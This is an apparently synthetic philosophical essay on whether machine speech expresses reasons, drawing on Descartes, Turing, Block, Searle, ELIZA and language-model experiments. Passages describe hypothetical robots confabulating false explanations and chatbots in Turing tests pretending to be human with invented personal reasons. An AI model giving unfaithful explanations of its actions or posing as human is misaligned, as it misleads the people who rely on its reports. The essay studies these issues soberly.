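# Can a Machine's Speech Express Reasons?

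## The question: four talking robots and three senses of "reason"

Machines now often explain themselves in words, as when a chatbot says why it refused a request or a robot says why it stopped. Philosophers of language, mind and action ask whether such a sentence expresses a reason, the way a person's "I did it because..." normally does. In recent years, researchers have also studied the question through experiments on language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Parts of the question are old. René Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could arrange words to answer everything people say in its presence. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their conversation, and John Searle objected in 1980 that a program could pass such a test without understanding anything.

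Take a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. It halts, and from its speaker comes the sentence "I stopped because someone was in the way." Engineers could build that robot in at least four ways:

- Robot A plays a recording. Someone read the sentence into a microphone at the factory, and a switch plays it whenever the motors stop.
- Robot B has a language model that composes a plausible sentence each time. The model receives the news that the robot has stopped and nothing else, because no data link runs to it from the braking system.
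- Robot C has a small program that looks up which sensor variable triggered the brakes and builds the sentence from that variable. If the person detector set off the brakes, the sentence mentions a person.
- Robot D runs on a single language model. The model takes in the sensor readings as text, issues the command to stop, and afterwards writes the explanation.

When a person is standing in the corridor, a bystander may hear the same words from all four robots. Suppose instead that the corridor is empty and the drive battery is flat, but a small reserve cell still powers the computer and the speaker.

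Robot A still blames a person, since its recording plays at every stop. Robot B will probably blame a person or a trolley, because those are what robots in corridors usually stop for. On some runs it might mention its battery and be right by luck. Robot C reports the battery only if low voltage is one of the variables that can trigger the brakes and the builders wrote a phrase for it. If the motors lose power without any variable triggering the brakes, robot C has no trigger to report.

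Robot D is hard to predict. If the battery voltage is among its readings, the model may well report it, but it may also write the familiar sentence about a person. And if the motors died on their own, the model never issued a stop command, so "I stopped because..." would explain a decision that did not occur. If the model had instead read "battery 2%" a minute earlier and then issued the stop command, the low battery would have caused the stop through the same system that produces the robot's speech.

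### Three senses of "reason"

Philosophers of action distinguish several senses of "reason", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sorts them by the question each answers.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or a belief, whether or not it moves anyone. If a person is standing in the corridor, that is a normative reason for the robot to stop, even if its sensors have failed and it rolls on. Normative reasons can conflict. If the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre, that counts against stopping for long, and what ought to happen depends on how the reasons weigh against each other.

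A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acted. When a human courier sees a man in front of her trolley and brakes, her motivating reason is that the man is there. Whether any of the four robots has a motivating reason is disputed, and the answer depends on what it takes to have beliefs and aims.

An explanatory cause is whatever in fact produced the behaviour, such as the flat battery. Philosophers often call these causes "explanatory reasons", but they usually mean something narrower by the term, such as the fact that the agent believed something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* also record a much broader usage, on which anything that helps to explain anything is an explanatory reason. This report uses "cause" to make clear that a flat battery can explain why a robot halted without being the robot's reason for halting, just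 as frost can explain why a pipe burst although the pipe had no reason to burst.

One fact can fill more than one of these roles. The fact that the battery is low favours pulling over to the side of the corridor, and a careful human driver might pull over in light of it. If the battery is low enough, it also halts the vehicle, regardless of what anyone thinks.

Different things can also fill these roles, as the encyclopedia shows with the example of Othello. He kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, but it doesn't favour killing her, because it never happened and would hardly favour murder even if it had. The fact that he believes she has been unfaithful explains the killing.

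In a milder version of the corridor case, the courier brakes because she mistakes a coat on a stand for a man. She will say that a man was in the way, which is false, but she will still have given her motivating reason correctly. Her answer is about the corridor, not her own mind. Most philosophers now take that at face value and hold that a motivating reason is what a person believes or supposes, rather than the state of believing it.

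Robot C's person detector can mistake the same coat for a person, making the robot brake and say "someone was in the way". That sentence is false about the corridor, but it will lead a technician straight to the sensor that stopped the robot. Robot B can make the opposite error, correctly reporting a person in its way when it actually stopped because of a loose cable. Any machine's "because" therefore needs two checks, one of its claim about the world and one of its claim about what moved the machine, since either claim can be true when the other is false.

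### Stating, having, acting on and expressing a reason

In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a Chancellor (a finance minister) introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours introducing it. But this Chancellor is corrupt, and the profit the tax will bring to her husband's low-sugar drinks company is what moves her. Suppose she then tells parliament that the tax will reduce child obesity, and believes it.

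She has stated a reason, since her words present a consideration as counting in favour of the tax. She also has that reason, in the sense that she believes the consideration and could count it in the tax's favour. But she did not act on it, because she was guided by the thought of the profit. Her speech therefore does not express the reason she acted on, even though every word may be true.

Having a reason and acting on it are easy to confuse, because people who have a good reason for what they did usually did it for that reason. The difference is clearer when someone has two reasons. A person may think it sensible to hoover early because there will be no time later, and may also relish the thought of annoying an inconsiderate neighbour, but be moved by only one of these. In an influential 1963 argument, Donald Davidson used such cases to support the view that the reason a person acts on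 is the one that causes the action.

A book can state a reason but do none of the other three. A novel may contain the line "I stopped because someone was in the way", but the book has not stopped for anything and holds no considerations. Robot A seems very similar to a book, except that it has a loudspeaker and a switch.

A speaker's words express the reason it acted on only if they depend on that reason, so that a different reason would have led to different words. Suppose robot B halts because its person detector has fired, and its language model, which received no information about this, produces "someone was in the way". The sentence correctly describes what triggered the brakes, but the model would have been just as likely to produce it if a loose cable had stopped the robot, so it does not express B's reason for halting.

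Robot C meets this condition for the causes its builders foresaw, but that alone does not show that it has reasons. The needle of a fuel gauge depends on the level in the tank, yet few people would say the gauge has a view about petrol. A sentence must therefore meet two requirements to express a reason. First, it must have the right link to what produced the act. Researchers can test this by experiment, and for language models they call the property faithfulness. Second, what produced the act must count as a reason, which no experiment on the link can settle. A machine might meet either requirement without meeting the other.

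### Scripted speech and ELIZA

Robots A and C both use scripted speech. People wrote the sentences, or pieces of them, in advance, and fixed rules trigger them. Actual robots do this too. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) reports that some researchers generate explanations from templates and from a robot's behaviour tree, which is a formal model of how the robot carries out its plan. This is robot C's method on a larger scale.

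Sometimes a company writes the words and presents them as a machine's. After a delivery robot smashed through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, the company behind it put up an advertisement there with a picture of the robot and a first-person apology in a speech bubble. According to CBS News' *Delivery robot apologizes for breaking CTA bus shelter*, the apology said that the robot, Nasir, "took 'breaking into the market' too literally" and was really sorry.

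Scripted speech can be much more flexible than this. The classic case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s and that many historians count as the first chatbot. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes the full method, which has three main parts.

The program first scans the typed sentence for keywords, which are ranked so that a more informative word can take precedence over a common one. Each keyword has a list of decomposition rules, templates that cut the sentence into numbered pieces. Each decomposition rule has several reassembly rules, which build a reply from the pieces.

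Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me." The word "you" is a keyword, and one of its templates is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits this template, which cuts it into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". One of the template's reassembly rules is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program replaces the 3 with the third piece and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

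The program never looks up what "hate" means. Weizenbaum compares it to a foreigner with a good ear who has caught only "you" and "me" and wants to appear interested. Had the user typed "It seems that you florp me", the program would have asked what made the user think it florped them. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program makes an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on" or brings up something it stored earlier in the conversation.

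The therapist script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix has an entry for "because". Its template, (0), matches any sentence, and ELIZA works through four replies in turn, starting with "Is that the real reason". Suppose someone types the robot's excuse, "Because someone was in the way". The word "was" outranks "because", so the program tries "was" first. The templates for "was" look for that word next to "I" or "you", and none of them fits. An instruction at the end of the list then sends the program to the next keyword, "because", and it replies "Is that the real reason". A therapist who asked this would be probing the excuse, but ELIZA keeps almost nothing that its users type, apart from a few stored phrases, and has no rule for judging the answer.

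In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe restoring Weizenbaum's original code from a printout in his archive and, in December 2024, getting it to run again on an emulated IBM 7094, the kind of computer it was written for. Anyone can check that each reply follows from a rule in the code that a person wrote.

### Pattern-based speech and language models

Nobody wrote robot B's sentences. Its speech is pattern-based, meaning that the system learned from examples which words tend to follow which, and composes something new each time. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) describes the basic operation as answering one kind of question, which is how a given fragment of text is likely to continue.

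The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The language model is, in effect, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the tokens so far and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "I stopped because", it might give "someone" a probability of 0.25, "there" 0.20 and "my" 0.10, and spread the rest over thousands of others (the figures are invented). The program then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating the process until the sentence ends. Each draw changes which tokens are likely next, so drawing "someone" makes "was" and then "in" likely, while drawing "my" may lead to a sentence about a battery.

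Write c for the context, meaning all the text that the model has in front of it, and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The formula makes robot B's trouble easy to see. What comes out depends on the parameters, on the luck of the draw and on c. If no reading from the brakes or the battery is part of c, then no such reading can make a difference to the sentence.

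Existing systems vary in what they give the language model. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), a paper about robots that describe their own navigation, prints the instructions its model receives. These cast the model as a mobile robot avoiding obstacles, and supply a caption of the camera image and a summary of a heatmap. The model must write a sentence that opens with "I see" and ends with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". The phrase has to suit the scene, but the instructions do not include which way the robot is about to turn. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) bases the explanation on camera images and the robot's predicted path. That path shows where the robot is heading, though not necessarily why the planner chose that way. Other designs surveyed in *Ontological grounding* give the model the robot's logs or its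 behaviour tree, which makes a robot like B somewhat more like C.

Training sets the parameters. The procedure runs through an enormous body of human writing, compares the model's probabilities at each point with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but a continuation need not be an answer. A bare model may well follow a question with three more, because human writing includes lists of questions. Shanahan describes one remedy, a hidden opening that presents the text as a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation.

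Developers also train the model further to act as an assistant, typically on sample dialogues and then with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more probable. The ratings may come from people or from automatic checks. In 2022 Shanahan could still describe the result as a slightly perturbed model of human text, but this stage of training has grown a great deal since. It affects everything an assistant says, including what it says about itself. A rater who sees only the finished text can reward an explanation for sounding sensible, but usually cannot check whether it is the right one.

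To turn an assistant into robot D, we need extra code that lets the model act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. It builds the prompts, passes the model's outputs to tools or motors, feeds the results back in, and repeats the cycle without a person steering each step. In robot D, the harness writes "person detected, 1.2 metres" into the context, the model produces the token for "stop", and the harness applies the brakes. So far, "decides to stop" refers only to this sequence. When a bystander asks why the robot stopped, the harness adds the question to the same context and the model continues from there.

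Many models also write a chain of thought, which is working written before the answer. Shanahan mentions the discovery that models did better on reasoning problems when the prompt told them to think step by step. Developers now train models to write such working without being told to. As with any other text the model writes, each token of the working becomes part of the context, so it can change the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Robot D might write "Someone is ahead. The path is blocked. I should stop" and then produce the stop command.

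Those three sentences are in the context when the model computes the probability of the stop command, so they can affect it. But the command might have been the same with the working deleted, so the sentences may not be robot D's reasons. The explanation that robot D gives afterwards raises a similar doubt. The model writes it from a context that contains the readings, the working and the command. In the usual design, the intermediate results that the model computed for earlier tokens also remain available while it writes later ones, so the explanation could draw on whatever determined the command. We can't tell from the explanation alone whether it does, or whether the model only produces what a robot in such a log would plausibly say.

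## Whether apt conversation shows that a machine has reason

People rarely know what goes on inside a stranger's head, but if her answers fit their questions, they assume that she thinks and has reasons for what she does. Three centuries before the first computers, philosophers were already asking whether people could justifiably assume the same of a machine.

### Descartes's two tests

In *Discourse on Method*, Descartes imagines machines built to look like living things. He thought animals were a kind of machine, so he writes that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey. But he argues that two tests would always distinguish a machine in human shape from a real person.

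Descartes's first test is language. He allows that a machine could utter words, and even words that suit what happens to its body. For example, it might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out that you have hurt it when you touch it in another. Robot A, with its recording and its switch, is a machine of this kind. But he cannot imagine a machine that arranges words in different ways to answer the sense of everything said in its presence, which he thinks even the dullest human being can do.

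The other test concerns action. A machine might do several things as well as people do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge. Excelling at one task does not show that a machine has reason, since a clock keeps time better than any person. Reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every sort of situation, whereas an organ needs a particular arrangement for each action.

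Both tests rest on the same argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A machine does each particular thing by means of a particular arrangement of its parts.
2. Answering whatever anyone might say, or coping with whatever might happen, takes an enormous variety of responses.
3. No machine could in practice contain that many arrangements.
4. So no machine can talk or act aptly across the board.
5. Human beings can.
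6. So human beings do it by something other than the arrangement of their parts, namely reason.

For step 3, Descartes uses the phrase "morally impossible", which in his day described something that involved no contradiction but was so unlikely that no sensible person would count on it. He was predicting what engineering could achieve and did not claim a strict proof.

Language models put step 1 in doubt. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, uses the same 405 billion parameters whether someone asks about the tides, a sonnet or a broken trolley. Nobody built a separate arrangement for each question. Any programmable computer already raises the same doubt, since one fixed machine can carry out endlessly many tasks when people give it different instructions.

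Descartes treated apt talk as a sign of reason because he thought that only reason could produce it. If a mechanism can produce it, then either a mechanism can have reason, or apt talk is a weaker sign of reason than he supposed. His argument doesn't settle which is true, and much of the later debate is about which to accept.

### Free, unbounded and appropriate speech

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky turned Descartes's remarks about speech into a claim about what is special in human language. He calls it the creative aspect of language use. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, explains its three features and argues that language models do not have them together:

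- Human speech is free of stimulus control. A person's surroundings may prompt her words but do not fix them, so someone looking at a red chair may say "red", or "chair", or that she is hungry, or nothing.
- It is unbounded, because there is no limit to the number of different sentences a speaker can produce and mean.
- It is appropriate. Her words fit the situation, and other people recognise them as something they might have thought or said themselves.

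Each feature is easy to get without the others. The output of a program that prints random words is unbounded and doesn't depend on the program's surroundings, but it is rarely appropriate. Robot C's sentences are appropriate, but a sensor variable determines them.

On stimulus control, Carchidi points out that a model given an input will always generate a likely continuation of it. The model will not decline to answer, change how it generates tokens or start a conversation unless someone's instructions provide for it. In his view, random sampling does not change this, because chance is not the same as freedom.

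Carchidi grants that models are unbounded in a weak sense, because they keep producing new combinations of words. He cites research that found new sentence structures in text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. He denies that they are unbounded in the strong sense, in which language serves as a general instrument of thought. Part of his evidence is an experiment by Kallini and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 models on artificial languages with rules that no human language follows. The models learned these languages, though less efficiently than natural ones, and Carchidi counts this as a difference from people. He may well be right, but a creature that could learn more kinds of grammar than we can might still think. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether models are good theories of human language than about whether they have reason.

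Developers train assistants to give answers that users find helpful and acceptable. Carchidi concludes that these answers are appropriate only in the sense that they serve a goal, whereas human speech suits its circumstances without being caused by them.

One reply is that the charge of stimulus control is ambiguous. It could mean that the output follows from the parameters, the context and random sampling. But a human speaker's words may also follow from the state of her brain and what she has just heard, and Chomsky and Carchidi do not claim to have shown otherwise. They think science may never be able to explain speech that is neither determined nor random. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could observe that people have this freedom and models lack it. The charge could also mean, more mildly, that the immediate surroundings alone fix the words, but that is false of many models. They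 answer the same question differently after different earlier conversations, and often when sampled twice from the same context.

Carchidi is more convincing when he says that chatbots speak only when spoken to. But a harness like the one that runs robot D makes this less strictly true, since it can keep a model going for hours without specifying whether or when to send a message. He could answer that a harness consists of instructions, which his claim already makes an exception for. But a night porter told to "ring me if anything looks wrong" is also following instructions, and we wouldn't say that they control what he says on the phone.

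His argument about appropriateness seems weaker. He infers the nature of what the training produced from the purpose of the training. Parents also have a clear goal when they reward a child for polite answers, yet when that child is an adult, her politeness can still be a response to the person in front of her.

Freedom from stimuli is also an odd thing to require of speech that expresses reasons. When the courier says that she braked because a man was in the way, she is free to keep quiet or talk about the weather instead. But if what she said did not depend on what she had seen, it would not express her reason. A machine could therefore lack the creative aspect of language use altogether and still report correctly what made it act.

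### Turing's game and Jefferson's objection

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opens with the question "Can machines think?" but almost at once replaces it with a game. He argues that if the ordinary use of the words settled the question, an opinion poll could answer it, which is absurd. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the starting version of the game, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden woman and a hidden man who is impersonating her. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. In most later versions, a person and a machine both try to seem human.

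Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. As *Who are you?* notes, this prediction is separate from the test itself, though people often quote its two numbers as the pass mark. A machine could fulfil the prediction and still be correctly identified in most of its games.

In a 1949 lecture, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected to talk of thinking machines. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto, and *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* quotes his condition that it do so "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". A good sonnet alone would not have satisfied Jefferson, because he was asking what caused it. This is close to asking whether the machine's words express anything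 that moved it to write them.

Turing answers that the only way to be certain that a machine feels would be to be that machine, and that the same goes for other people. Anyone who insists on certainty will therefore have to doubt every mind but their own. He concludes that since we politely assume that other people think, we should accept a fair test for machines too. This argument works well against a demand for certainty but less well against someone who only wants good evidence, because we have more evidence about other people than their talk. They also have brains like ours and grew up much as we did.

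Turing imagines an oral examination in which a machine is questioned about a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing says examiners use such questions to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has learned it parrot-fashion.

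In each question of this exchange, the examiner asks for a reason to prefer one word over another, and the follow-up tests whether the machine can defend its answer. ELIZA, which had no rule for judging anything its users typed, would have failed at the second question. The examination tests whether a machine can give good reasons for a word when asked, but it does not show whether those reasons led the machine to choose the word. Many human poets also choose words by ear and find the justification afterwards.

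### What happened when researchers ran the test

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported results from a controlled version of the game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. They played 1,023 games. The journal paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer replication.

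All the language models received a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and facts about the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. In the 15-minute replication, 205 other Prolific participants played 396 games, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives Jones and Bergen's figures for the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, which would be 50% if interrogators were guessing at random.

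| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human more often than they took the actual human for one. The result for Llama is less clear, since the undergraduates picked the real person slightly more often, and 108 games are too few to tell a small real difference from luck. ELIZA, a 1960s program with a list of keywords, scored 27%, three points below the 30% in Turing's prediction.

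The models did much worse without the persona, so part of their success was due to the people who wrote it, who knew what looks human. Jones and Bergen reply that every system needs some instruction, and that a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. But they also concede that the human witnesses might have matched the model's score if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

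Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, avoided the problem of the researchers' prompt by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that their human players received and having it write its own persona. They ran the game in Finnish, expecting the model to struggle because it had probably seen far less Finnish than English. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided 3. That is no better than guessing, but the sample is so small that judges who could spot the machine two times out of three might well produce a result like this by bad luck. The judges did worst when they relied on style, because they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author.

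Speech is harder to fake than typed text, at least for the systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation. Listeners correctly identified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine. A robot in a corridor speaks aloud, so the typed results may overstate how easily it would pass as human.

Interrogators in the typed tests made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as in Turing's oral examination, in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators who judged a witness human for not knowing something that any AI should know were right more often than most. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. That seems right, and humanlikeness is different from reason, because a very clever machine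 that made no effort to hide what it was would score zero.

The results do bear on Descartes's language test, which requires only apt replies to whatever people say. The models did well on this, though not perfectly. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or used well-known tricks for making a model abandon its instructions. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. In the American tests, by contrast, questions about human experiences were among the least useful. The results may differ because it takes experience of climbing to notice what is missing from an answer about it.

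A further difficulty is that the model wins by pretending to be human. If an interrogator asks why it is tired, a good answer for the persona is that it stayed up too late, but this is false because the model does not sleep. UC San Diego quotes Jones as saying that the test "is a game about lying for the models". A high score therefore shows that a model can produce fitting reasons on demand, including reasons that could not be its own.

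### Block's lookup table

Segersven and Henttonen think that people who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underrate how much competence fluent conversation takes. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse fluently but, he argued, have no competence at all. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested something similar in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave exactly alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. He supports this with the following machine.

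Suppose a large team goes through every possible typed conversation of some fixed length, say an hour, and stores on a tape only those in which the second party always answers sensibly. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine searches the tape for a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the reply that comes next. Each time the judge types again, it searches for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply, until the hour is up.

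The machine's replies are all sensible because the team threw out every conversation that contained a silly one. If the judge asks why a spring day won't do, the machine prints a good answer about scansion. Block thinks it has about as much intelligence as a toaster, because it only compares strings of characters and copies one out.

Block's argument does not depend on judges being gullible. People who take ELIZA for a human would discover their mistake if they asked better questions, but no question within the hour will expose Block's machine, because its replies really are sensible. Unlike Searle's Chinese room argument, which applies to programs of every kind, Block's objection is to one particular way of producing replies. He leaves open that some other program might be intelligent.

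Whether Block refutes Turing depends on what Turing was proposing. In a later essay, Block calls the imitation game an influential behaviourist definition of intelligence, meaning one based only on how a thing behaves. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) instead reads it as a thought experiment about what digital computers might become. Turing's opening lines favour the second reading, since he says he will not attempt a definition. But whatever Turing meant, people who infer reason from good conversation still have to answer Block's lookup-table objection.

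#### How big the table would be

Suppose that the whole conversation is 1,000 tokens long, which is a few pages, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Each of the 1,000 positions can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish, which makes up most of these strings, would still leave too many. If only two tokens on average made sense at each position, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰¹. The builders could also save space by storing a single reply to each remark, so that only the judge's words multiply the possibilities. If the judge types half of the tokens and may type anything, there would still be about 10²³⁴⁹ entries.

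Block's machine will never be built, because its table would be too large. Whether we can therefore ignore it depends on what the example is meant to show. If someone says that intelligence just is the ability to converse sensibly, an imaginable counterexample is enough to show that the two are different. The table's size matters a lot, though, if the claim is only that sensible conversation is good evidence of intelligence. When we meet something that converses well for an hour on any subject, we can be sure that it is not consulting Block's table.

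The number also supports part of Descartes's argument. Block's machine has a separate arrangement for each reply, and 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ is a good reason to call such a machine "morally impossible". But Descartes was wrong to think that all machines must work that way.

#### Whose intelligence the replies show

The table's conversation does seem to display the intelligence of the people who sorted the strings. Block agrees, and takes this to support his view, since the intelligence is then not the machine's. A defender of Turing might answer that the judge made no real mistake, because she correctly inferred that there was intelligence behind the words.

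But a judge who wants to know why something was said needs to know where the intelligence is. If the reply about scansion shows a grasp of poetry, that grasp belongs to the person who wrote the reply years earlier, not to the machine. The table differs from robot A only in having an unimaginably large number of recordings.

The same argument is harder to apply to language models, even though people wrote nearly everything the models learned from. Somebody once looked at each reply in the table, in the conversation where it appears, and approved it, whereas nobody ever looked at most of what a language model says. People did shape the system that produced the words, but parents and teachers also shape the people who speak, and we don't credit an adult's remarks to her former teachers.

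Another objection is that Block's machine does lack intelligence, but that its conversation shows this, without any need to look at its inner workings. For instance, the machine can't say what time it is or remark on a person who has just walked in. If these failures are what show that it lacks intelligence, then behaviour is a good guide after all. But the builders could answer this objection by adding a clock and some sensors and treating the readings as further tokens. The table would grow again, and the machine would then say "someone was in the way" when its sensors had detected a person and "my battery was flat" when they had measured a low voltage. Its words would depend on the facts in the right way, but it would still only be finding a string and copying the next part.

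### Whether a language model is such a table

One could in principle write down a language model's inputs and outputs as a table, because the model accepts a limited length of text and returns a list of probabilities for each possible text. That doesn't mean the model works by looking up entries in a table. A pocket calculator can multiply any two three-digit numbers without storing a list of the products, even though one could write that list down.

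Llama is too small to be a table that lists the next token for every possible context. Suppose each of its 405 billion parameters takes up 16 bits, a common format. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 50,000. If the model stored only next tokens, it could therefore hold at most 405 billion entries. That would cover all 2.5 billion possible contexts of two tokens, but there are 125 trillion contexts of three tokens, about 300 times as many as it could store. Yet Llama held 15-minute conversations and passed for human in over half of them. It must therefore use the same parameters for a vast number of different contexts.

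There is also evidence against a partial table, which may seem more plausible and would hold remarks people have actually made and copy the nearest match. Models do memorise some of what they read, but the new sentence structures that researchers found in GPT-2's output show that even an old and small model did more than copy. Carchidi rightly cautions, though, that one can't assume any given passage is new. The Turing tests provide some evidence too. The prompts contained news from after the models' training had ended, and the interrogators could type what they liked, so no stored text could have included those conversations.

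A system that computes its replies instead of looking them up in a table doesn't necessarily have reason. ELIZA doesn't use such a table either. Its templates fit endlessly many sentences that Weizenbaum never thought of, but nobody credits it with reason for that. Once we know that a system computes its replies, someone still has to look inside to find out what it computes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes an experiment on rhyme. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A model produces one token at a time, so it might have written most of that line before choosing a rhyme.

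To find out, the researchers broke down the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to be active when a particular word or idea is involved. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The earlier words of the line changed as well as the last one, so the feature helped to determine how the model got to the end of the line.

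A table could print the same couplet, but it would contain no representation of the coming rhyme that a researcher could replace with another word. The finding is probably the clearest evidence that a language model can settle on an ending and choose words that lead to it. But it comes from one model and a simple kind of verse, and the researchers say their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Further argument would also be needed to show that a model that represents a rhyme in advance wants to produce it. On Block's view, though, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it, so findings like this bear on the question far more directly than a machine's success in fooling judges.

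### Questioning the four robots

A bystander who talks to the robots in the hospital corridor will soon expose robot A, since it can say only one thing. Robot C takes slightly longer to expose because it can name its trigger, but it has no phrase to answer her if she asks whether the person was hurt. Its builders can write more phrases, but she can always ask a question that those phrases don't answer.

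Robots B and D can answer all of her questions. If she asks what the person in the way was wearing, B may describe a blue coat although the corridor is empty. If she asks whether B would have stopped for a trolley, it will say yes and give a sensible reason. Turing's examiner might be satisfied with these answers. Judged by conversation, then, B ranks far above robot C, although only C's sentence depends on what triggered its brakes. To catch B, she needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the brake log or a look down the corridor.

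The log is less help with robot D, because the order of its entries won't show whether the reading "person detected" led to the stop command. To find out, someone would have to test the stop command as Lindsey and colleagues tested the rhyme. They could look for a feature that represents a person ahead, suppress it if they find it, and see whether the robot still stops and what reason it then gives.

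## The Chinese room: whether following rules for symbols is understanding

Even if researchers traced every step from robot D's sensor reading to its explanation, John Searle would have said they had found no understanding, because a program only rearranges symbols according to their shapes. He argued for this with the Chinese room. If he is right, a machine that produces "I stopped because someone was in the way" has copied out a reason without giving one, as a typist might in a language she can't read.

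### The story programs and the room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) was replying to a specific claim that retellings often leave out. At Yale, Roger Schank and his colleagues had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer no because they know how restaurants work. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, using a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in a restaurant.

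Some people concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that the program explained how human beings understand stories. Searle calls this position "strong AI". He does not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer only as a useful tool for studying the mind. He adds in a note that he is not attributing the strong claims to Schank. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 1978 paper in which Schank wrote that his program understood stories. He was making the fairly modest claim that the program could build a linked chain of causes representing what took place. By 2015 he was denying that any computer could understand what people tell it.

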